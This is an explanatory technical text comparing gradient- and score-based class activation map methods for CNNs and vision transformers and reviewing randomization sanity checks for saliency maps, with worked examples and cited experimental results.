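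## Choosing how gradients weight the feature maps

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so a unit of activation in a given channel counts equally toward the class at every position. Later methods compute this weight differently or give each position its own weight. How much the choice matters depends mainly on the layers between the feature maps and the class score.

### Where one weight per channel is exact, and where it fails

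The assumption holds exactly in a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, because a channel's derivatives are then the same at every position, as the previous section showed. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples.

A network that flattens its feature maps before a linear layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position. It could learn to treat blue as evidence for "airplane" at the top of an image, where blue is probably sky, and as evidence against "airplane" at the bottom, where blue is probably water. Averaging each channel's weights over all positions hides that difference.

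The smallest example has one channel, two positions, no bias and a linear last layer. The activations are $(1, 4)$ and the gradients are $(3, -1)$, so the class score is

$$S_c = 3 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 4 = -1$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and produces the map $(1, 4)$, which marks the second position as the strongest evidence for the class even though that position lowers the class score. Multiplying each gradient by its own activation instead gives $(3, -4)$. These products add up to the score of −1, and the negative one is the second position's contribution. Setting the second activation to zero accordingly raises the score from −1 to 3.

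No other channel weight would fix the map. Any single number $w$ turns $(1, 4)$ into $(w, 4w)$, and the two cells always have the same sign and the same ratio. As Draelos and Carin put it, each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map must copy the pattern of positive and negative values in the feature map or invert it completely. With many channels, the errors can partly cancel or add up. If $g_k(x,y)$ is the gradient and $\bar g_k$ its average over positions, the gap between Grad-CAM and the products at a given cell, before the ReLU, is

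$$\sum_k \big(\bar g_k - g_k(x,y)\big)\, f_k(x,y)$$

A channel therefore distorts the map most where it is strongly active and its gradient is far from the average.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin propose to skip the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y)$$

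A ReLU, normalization and enlargement follow, as in Grad-CAM. The cost is also the same, at one forward and one backward pass.

For a network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the map divides up the class score exactly. Write $w_k^c(x,y)$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. The score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

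The score's derivative with respect to $f_k(x,y)$ is $w_k^c(x,y)$, so the inner sum is $H_c(x,y)$. The cells of the map therefore add up to the score minus the bias, and each cell equals how much the score would fall if every activation at that position became zero. In these networks the gradients are the trained weights, so software can read them directly without a backward pass.

With global average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM up to a constant factor. Applied to the pixels instead of a convolutional layer, it becomes gradient times input, an older method whose maps are noisy and hardly differ between classes.

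Draelos and Carin measured how much Grad-CAM's maps differ from HiResCAM's on PASCAL VOC 2012. They replaced the pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with an extra 512-channel convolutional layer and a fully connected layer, because the two methods give identical maps on standard ResNets and DenseNets. They then trained the networks on 7,087 images using only image-level labels. The HiResCAM map served as the reference for the locations the model used, so HiResCAM's own distance was zero for every class. On the 1,449 validation images, Grad-CAM's mean distance from that reference ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane" in the ResNet, and from 0.70 to 2.80 in the DenseNet. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM's division of the score on real photographs, but the evidence that this division is exact comes from the proof.

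Grad-CAM did slightly better at covering objects. On the ResNet, its mean IoU with hand-drawn object outlines was 31.8, compared with 29.1 for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4 and 28.9. Draelos and Carin chose the best brightness threshold separately for each method, class and network, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the gap. They suggest that Grad-CAM's maps extend beyond the regions the model used, which helps when outlining a whole object.

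A crowd-sourced comparison supports this explanation. Forty-two workers saw Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, without the methods' names, for 250 image-class pairs from the ResNet. They judged which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the labelled object, giving 3,750 answers in total. They chose Grad-CAM's area as bigger more often than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother for all 20, and as more focused on the object for 18. For "dog", 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's area bigger and 14% HiResCAM's. Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore often prefer Grad-CAM, even though HiResCAM gives the exact account of these networks.

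But Grad-CAM does not always enlarge the region. For "potted plant", respondents rated HiResCAM's area as bigger in 68% of answers and Grad-CAM's in only 22%. In one example, the Grad-CAM map made it look as if the network had used only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the image. An averaged map can therefore hide a model's reliance on the background, which is one thing people use these maps to find. Draelos and Carin also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

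### Limits of the guarantee

The proof applies only to the last convolutional layer, and only when a single fully connected layer follows it. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM comes with a guarantee in other networks. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing an architecture for which the proof holds.

Adding a second layer with a ReLU can make HiResCAM's products of gradient and activation differ from the change in score when a position's activations are removed. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 3)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations at two positions and both equal 2. The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each position. Setting either activation to zero lowers the score by only 1, because the ReLU stops it at zero. The products still describe the network's behaviour close to this input.

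VGG-16 applies 2×2 max pooling to its last feature maps before several fully connected layers. Only the largest activation in each block passes through, so apart from ties, at most one position in four has a non-zero gradient in any channel. HiResCAM assigns zero to the other positions in that channel. Grad-CAM averages the gradients and applies the same weight across the whole feature map, which makes the result smoother but also highlights positions that had no influence through that channel.

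Even where the proof holds, HiResCAM divides the score among the cells of a late feature map, not among pixels. Cells at that depth have wide receptive fields. In VGG-16, adding up the layers' windows gives a receptive field of 196×196 pixels for a cell of the last convolutional layer, in an image of 224×224. HiResCAM can show exactly how much a cell contributed, but the pixels responsible may lie well outside the spot highlighted in the heatmap.

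### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) wanted maps that cover whole objects and every instance of a class in the image. They illustrate how Grad-CAM falls short with three feature maps that respond to different parts of an object, at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions. In each map, the activation and gradient are both 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's channel weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts almost disappear from the heatmap.

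Their solution keeps one weight per channel but replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. The coefficients come from second and third derivatives of an exponential of the class score. For networks with ReLUs, these reduce to powers of the first derivative, so one backward pass is enough. In the simplified form given by Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, and leaving out a constant factor that normalization removes, the weight is

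$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big)}{2 + g_k(x,y)\sum_{u,v} f_k(u,v)}$$

Lerma and Lucas found several faults in the derivation. It starts from one equation per class but has far more unknowns, so the equation alone cannot determine the coefficients. It also treats the coefficients as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the activations. Finally, replacing $e^{S}$ with $e^{2S}$ would be equally legitimate but give different coefficients.

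In practice, the Grad-CAM++ coefficients hardly vary. For a sample image in VGG-16, Lerma and Lucas found that they lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.53 after outliers were removed, and results were similar for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2. If every coefficient is about one half, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero, since normalization removes the factor of one half. Lerma and Lucas conclude that any advantage over Grad-CAM comes mainly from dropping negative gradients. They also cite an experiment in the original Grad-CAM++ paper in which including negative gradients made the results much worse.

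They also report extreme coefficients, down to about −1.4 million, and call the computation numerically unstable. *FD-CAM* (2022), which combines gradient weights with score-based ones, raises a similar concern about higher-order derivatives. But the instability should rarely affect the heatmap. When the feature maps come out of a ReLU, the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and the numerator is zero there.

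More importantly, Grad-CAM++ gives no channel a negative weight. A channel that counts against the class can no longer cancel one that counts for it, so the map covers more of the image. In the two-position example, the weight is $3/17$ and the map, about $(0.18, 0.71)$, still wrongly favours the second position. Multiplying gradient by activation is a simpler solution to the problem of the three unequal parts, because it gives 1 at all 21 active positions.

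### LayerCAM and XGrad-CAM

LayerCAM also drops negative gradients but keeps the positive ones at their own positions:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big)\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Eshghi and colleagues explain that this lets the method collect fine detail from shallower layers, where a single weight summarizes a large feature map more crudely. The method needs one backward pass. In the example, it gives $(3, 0)$, so it finds the position that raised the score but cannot show that the other position lowered the score.

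With several channels, LayerCAM can also highlight a position that lowers the score overall. Suppose that at one position, one channel contributes 3 to the score and another contributes −5. HiResCAM adds these to get −2, which the final ReLU sets to 0. LayerCAM removes the negative gradient before adding, so it gives the position a value of 3.

XGrad-CAM goes back to one weight per channel but averages the gradients in proportion to the activations:

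$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)}$$

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, describe its purpose as emphasizing regions that are both strongly active and highly influential. The formula determines each channel's total contribution, but not how that total is distributed across positions. In the example, the weight is −0.2 and the map is $(-0.2, -0.8)$. The cells add up to the correct total of −1, but the first position now appears to count against the class.

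### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) do not use gradients in *Score-CAM*. They argue that gradients can vanish or become noisy, and that a channel with a high Grad-CAM weight may add little to the class score when the network sees only the region that channel highlights. In one example comparing three channels, the channel with the highest weight (0.035) raised the class score least.

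Score-CAM enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses the result $H_k$ as a mask. The weight comes from the score on the masked image, compared with the score on a baseline image $I_b$, such as a black one:

$$\alpha_k^c = S_c(I \odot H_k) - S_c(I_b)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The method needs a full forward pass for every channel, so the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 takes 512 passes. Dekdegue and colleagues mention a faster variant, Group-CAM, which masks the image with groups of similar feature maps.

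Score-CAM's mask tests a region of the image rather than the channel itself. Hiding the rest of the image changes the activations of every channel in the network, so the score may rise because of features that channel $k$ does not detect. A high Score-CAM weight therefore shows that the region where the channel is active contains useful evidence, but not that the class score depends on the channel.

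Wang and colleagues' published algorithm also passes the scores through a softmax over the channels so that the weights add up to 1. This makes every weight positive, so Score-CAM loses evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM++ does. They found that the kind of score matters too. On an image of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" highlighted both animals when computed with scores from before the network's own softmax, but separated them when computed with probabilities.

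Ablation-CAM tests the channel directly. It sets one whole feature map to zero, computes the new score $S_c^{(k)}$ and uses the relative change as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

Measuring how the score changes when each channel is removed also takes one forward pass per channel, but only through the layers after the feature maps, whereas each Score-CAM pass starts from the image. The resulting weight measures the actual effect of removing the channel, which a gradient only approximates. But it is less suitable as a multiplier for the feature map. With global average pooling and no bias, removing a channel changes the score by $w_k^c$ times the channel's mean activation. Multiplying the feature map by this number counts the activation twice, so the result differs from the CAM map even in networks where CAM is exact.

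Dividing by a negative score also reverses the sign of the weight. In the two-position example, removing the channel raises the score from −1 to 0, which is a drop of −1. Dividing that drop by the original score of −1 gives a weight of +1, so a harmful channel appears helpful.

| Method | Map in the example, before the final ReLU | Computation per map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (1, 4) | One forward and one backward pass |
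| Grad-CAM++ | (0.18, 0.71) | One forward and one backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | (−0.2, −0.8) | One forward and one backward pass |
| HiResCAM | (3, −4) | One forward and one backward pass |
| LayerCAM | (3, 0) | One forward and one backward pass |
| Ablation-CAM | (1, 4) | One forward pass, then a partial one per channel |
| Score-CAM | Ratio of 1 to 4; size depends on the image | One forward pass, then a full one per channel |

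Some methods merge finished maps. Fusion-CAM removes the weakest cells of a Grad-CAM map and combines the rest with a Score-CAM map, weighting each map by the score the network gives the image masked with it. The final value at each position moves towards the larger of the combined and Score-CAM values where the two agree, and towards their average where they differ. Dekdegue and colleagues expect this to keep sharp detail while covering more of the object. But agreement between the maps is weak evidence that a region is correct, because both start from the same feature maps and give each channel a single weight. The merged value at a position also no longer measures a contribution to the score or the effect of a single intervention.

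### Comparing a class with its rivals

All of these methods can explain why a class scored high without explaining why it beat a similar class. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are almost identical because the blue body raises both scores, but the species differ mainly in their wings.

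Finer-CAM changes the number to explain. It takes the gradient of $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Differentiation is linear, so the channel weights become

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d$$

Suppose one channel responds to a blue body and has a weight of 3 for both species, while another responds to the wings and has a weight of 1 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala. If each channel has an activation of 2 where it responds, the ordinary grosbeak map gives 6 to the body and 2 to the wings. With the default $\gamma = 0.6$, the body falls to 2.4 and the wings stay at 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the body falls to 0 and the wings still stay at 2. Since $\gamma$ determines how much of the shared evidence remains in the map, its value should appear beside the map.

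Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, head or back of a bird called the Andean siskin, depending on which of three similar species Zhang and colleagues compared it with. By default, they average the weighted sums for the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. Since everything before the ReLU is linear, a single backward pass from the averaged score difference gives the same result.

As with maps of a probability, a bright region may only be evidence against the rival class rather than for the target class. Computing a separate map for each class and keeping the negative values can reveal this.

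The comparison also works with other weightings. Zhang and colleagues combine it with LayerCAM and Score-CAM. For Score-CAM, they subtract $\gamma$ times the rival's score on each masked image. Applying the comparison to HiResCAM would keep the guarantee in networks with one fully connected layer, so the cells would add up to $S_c - \gamma S_d$, apart from the biases.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, select the rivals from the network's own mistakes. They use a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for every other on held-out images, and take the three classes most often confused with the target. If $\bar\gamma$ is the mean gradient of the rivals' scores and $\gamma_c$ the gradient of the target's score, CASE keeps only the part of $\gamma_c$ that is perpendicular to $\bar\gamma$:

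$$\gamma_c^{\perp} = \gamma_c - \lambda\bar\gamma, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle \gamma_c, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. CASE therefore performs the same kind of subtraction as Finer-CAM, but computes the strength $\lambda$ separately for each image. It needs one gradient for the target, one for each rival, and labelled images for the confusion matrix. Williamson and colleagues write the final step as the product of $\gamma_c^{\perp}$ and the feature maps but describe it as a weighted sum over those maps. An implementer therefore has to decide whether to average the gradients over positions, and averaging would bring back the original problem.

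If the target and its rivals have nearly parallel gradients, almost nothing remains after the subtraction. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the remaining gradient was shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original. That threshold is so low that a remainder of 1% would pass, and normalization would still stretch the resulting map to full brightness, so the length of the remainder is worth reporting with the map.

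Contrastive maps can also miss regions that strongly affect the score. For example, evidence shared by several bird species may be essential for recognising a bird but not help to tell the species apart. Williamson and colleagues give this as an explanation for CASE's weaker results on VGG when they covered the highlighted pixels. A later section compares these results with those of other methods.

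### Matching the method to the network and the question

For a standard ResNet with global average pooling, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at the last convolutional layer, and there is little reason to use a more complicated method to explain a single class score. For a network that flattens its feature maps before one linear layer, HiResCAM is the clear choice because it needs no more computation than Grad-CAM and divides the score exactly among positions. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, algebra alone no longer shows which method is better. Averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, may suppress noise, but it may equally erase real differences between positions, so the choice has to rest on tests of the particular network.

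Earlier layers offer more spatial detail, which favours LayerCAM or HiResCAM over methods that use a single weight per channel. But a sharper outline is not evidence of a more faithful map because, as Eshghi and colleagues warn, gradients become noisier in shallow layers and high resolution can amplify noise.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are reasonable choices for outlining whole objects because they give wider coverage. Explaining why a network chose one species over a similar one calls for a contrastive method, with the other species specified as the alternative. Score-CAM suits a deployed system that exposes activations and scores but does not allow backpropagation. The change in score that Ablation-CAM computes is more useful than the finished heatmap for finding out whether the network depends on a particular channel.

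### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a patch token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid of tokens. Taking the same entry from every token produces a grid that can serve as a feature map, and the formulas above apply unchanged.

The architecture determines whether the result is exact. If the network averages its final patch tokens and feeds the average to a linear layer, CAM's algebra still applies and one weight per entry is correct. Many vision transformers instead classify from a separate class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. The final patch tokens then have no influence on the class score, so their gradients are zero. The map has to be computed from tokens before the last attention step, and because the layers that follow are not linear,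 HiResCAM's guarantee no longer holds.

Tokens can also contain negative numbers, unlike feature maps after a ReLU. A positive gradient multiplied by a negative activation lowers the score, so keeping only positive gradients, as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ do, no longer selects the evidence for a class. HiResCAM keeps the sign of the product of gradient and activation.

A token's position is also harder to interpret. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolutions build locality into a network, while attention carries long-range relations between patches. A token in a late layer may contain information from anywhere in the image, so dividing the score exactly among tokens would still not divide it among regions of the image. Other methods for transformers follow the attention weights or propagate relevance backwards through the attention layers. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention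 alone is not an explanation, partly because information also travels through residual connections that bypass attention.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, uses a written prompt in place of a fixed class. When Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to map "red epaulets" on a bird, the response was weak. When they subtracted the score for the prompt "bird", the map showed the red patches much more clearly. The wording of both prompts is therefore part of the method, and different wording may produce a different map from the same image and model.

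## Checking that a map depends on the trained model

A network with random weights also has feature maps and gradients, so every method in the previous section will produce a heatmap for it. If that heatmap resembles the one from the trained network, the method reveals little about what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomization tests based on this idea.

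### The two tests

The weight randomization test has four steps:

1. Make a map for one image and class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Make the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, repeat step 3, and continue until no trained weights remain.

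Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. In another version, they randomize a single layer and leave the others as trained. This shows which layers the map depends on.

The label randomization test compares maps from two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labeled "coat". Large networks can memorize shuffled labels. Those that Adebayo and colleagues trained this way reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

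Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 blocks. They also ran it on two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers. They trained the small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The label test used only the small networks, and its Grad-CAM results come from the convolutional one.

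### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures, two of which are rank correlations. These compare how the pixels are ordered by value, one using signed values and the other absolute values. Suppose a map has the values (4, −3, 2, −1) at four pixels and changes to (4, 3, −2, −1) after randomization. The rank correlation is 0.2 with signed values but 1 with absolute values, because both maps become (4, 3, 2, 1).

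The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ in small windows, here five pixels wide, and averages the results. For each window it is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the mean value in the window, $v$ the variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance between the two maps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The left factor compares brightness and the right one compares the pattern of light and dark.

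The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients, which here are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the gradients used in backpropagation. For each block of 16×16 pixels, the software counts the directions in which brightness changes, then correlates the counts of the two maps. The measure responds mainly to outlines.

For reference, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

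### Results for each method

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. In the label test, the area that Grad-CAM highlighted became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in the weight test, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They also made guided backpropagation maps of a child's bone X-ray with a trained Inception v4 and a completely random one, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

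Guided Grad-CAM probably fails, even though the heatmap in it passes, because its fine lines come from guided backpropagation and survive randomization.

In the label test, guided backpropagation maps did change visibly. But they still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, so a viewer could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

The maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, changed substantially. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that they came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

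Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the maps still resembled the originals by SSIM, gradient histograms and absolute rank correlation. Signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) notes that the original study gives no verdict on two methods, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing.

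The outline comes from multiplying by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by running integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication. Without it, SSIM after randomization was almost half as high. Signed rank correlation was close to zero in both versions from the first randomized layer onwards. They recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of a map is just the image.

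### Why Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure

For Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM curve lay at the top, clustered with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that failed. By this measure, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as theirs did, so anyone relying on SSIM alone would have to fail all three.

One explanation comes from the SSIM formula. The last feature maps of Inception v3 have 8×8 cells, so each cell covers about 37 pixels of the enlarged heatmap. If two neighbouring cells differ by 0.2, the interpolated map changes by only about 0.02 across a five-pixel window, and its variance there is about 0.00006. For maps scaled from −1 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0036, far larger than this variance. The right-hand factor therefore stays at about 0.94 even if the two maps slope in opposite directions.

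That leaves mostly the comparison of brightness, which gives a value near 1 wherever both maps are dark. If the bright patch of a heatmap moves from one side of the image to the other, SSIM drops in those two places but stays high everywhere else. A grainy map tends to score lower after randomization, which favors it in this test, because its pattern varies strongly within each window and rarely matches the original. SSIM therefore partly measures how coarse a method's maps are.

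### Edge detectors

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps of some explanation methods. The maps that most resembled edges, those from guided backpropagation and its variants, also changed least under randomization. Viewers can easily read a picture of edges as an explanation, because an object's edges often lie where they expect the evidence for its class.

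A very small network shows how edges can appear without training. Suppose it slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get its output $l$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the ReLUs are all open or all shut, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are open and others shut, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edge therefore shows up for almost any filter, trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers.

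### Why guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derived a stronger result for guided backpropagation. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with all weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The weight $v$ connects the output of a filter $w$ at an image patch $y$ to the class score.

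Guided backpropagation keeps a filter's contribution only if the filter responds to the patch, so that $w^Ty > 0$, and the backward signal is positive, so that $v > 0$. The average contribution over many filters is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^Ty>0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the patch itself, up to scale. For a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0), for example, the method keeps only filters whose first entry is positive. Their second entries are positive as often as negative and cancel out, which leaves a multiple of (1, 0).

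Putting all the patches back in their places gives an approximate copy of the image that doesn't depend on the class. The plain gradient keeps both the positive and negative values of $v$. These cancel on average, so in a random network the plain gradient gives only noise.

The averaging works well because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculate that a layer whose filters cover 3×3 pixels in three colours needs at most on the order of 1,000 filters to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, even though they had shrunk the image for the fully connected network. Deconvolution produced noise in the small random network, but it also recovered the image when they added max pooling.

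In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the image, while in the trained network much of the background disappeared. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so these patches are missing from the map. When they kept the trained weights up to the fifth block of convolutional layers and randomized everything above it, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network.

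This finding qualifies the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. Its maps depend on the convolutional layers, which determine the patches that get through, but hardly at all on the layers that turn those patches into a class. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a panda, adversarially altered so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the plain gradient map a lot but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

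### Whether the task decides the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation may fail because of the images chosen for the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map might highlight the digit for both a trained and a random network. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare trained and random networks on several tasks.

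They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to identify.

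In the last task, Yona and Greenfeld trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but it highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the same network before this training. The plain gradient did the same, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

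They showed only example maps, without similarity scores, and did not test Grad-CAM or repeat the label test. These maps are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights, but they do not establish whether the method shows the evidence for a chosen class. The theory of Nie and colleagues can account for both findings. Convolutional layers trained on the pairs could learn not to respond to baboons, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out whichever class the user chose.

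### Problems with randomizing from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between the weight test and a test that blurs parts of the image. For 1,000 ImageNet images on three networks, they replaced the 30 patches that each map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how much the network's output for the class fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this measure, although all three do better than it in the weight test.

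Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance between two maps is never negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random pixels have zero covariance, so a method that produced random noise without using the network would get one of the best scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based maps an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

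The order of randomization also matters because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after the top layers are randomized.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues prove this for a neuron with two groups of inputs. For example, the groups might be equally large, with every activation in one at least ten times as big as any in the other. The theorem then gives a chance of at most about 3% that the strong group contributes a positive amount and the weak group contributes at least as much.

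Their main comparison leaves out Grad-CAM, but the same reasoning applies to it. In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, randomizing that layer replaces the channel weights and leaves the feature maps $f_k$ as they were. If the new weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the weighted sum at position $(x,y)$ has the standard deviation

$$s\,\sqrt{\sum_k f_k(x,y)^2}$$

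Positions with strong activations are therefore still likely to have the most extreme values. The ReLU turns them into a bright patch if the sum is positive and a blank one if it is negative. So for some random weights, the heatmap will highlight the same object as before.

Networks with skip connections change even less when a layer is randomized. A skip connection copies a layer's input past the layer, so the signal survives. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals and the map stayed largely the same. A faithful map should stay the same here, because the network still behaves much as it did. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

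### Revised tests

Two of the researchers behind that critique co-wrote *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both from the top down and from the bottom up. Randomizing a single layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance in either order. But the maps changed more and faster from the bottom up, and guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, changed clearly.

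They also propose two new versions of the test. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. This lowered the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap remained, so either the averaging leaves too much noise or other differences between the methods matter more.

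Efficient MPRT needs only two maps per image, one from the trained network and one from a completely random network. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative increase in entropy from the trained to the random network. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a more disordered map when the network's output becomes more random.

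In this version, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order in the original study. Grad-CAM ranks below randomly generated maps in some settings, though by small margins.

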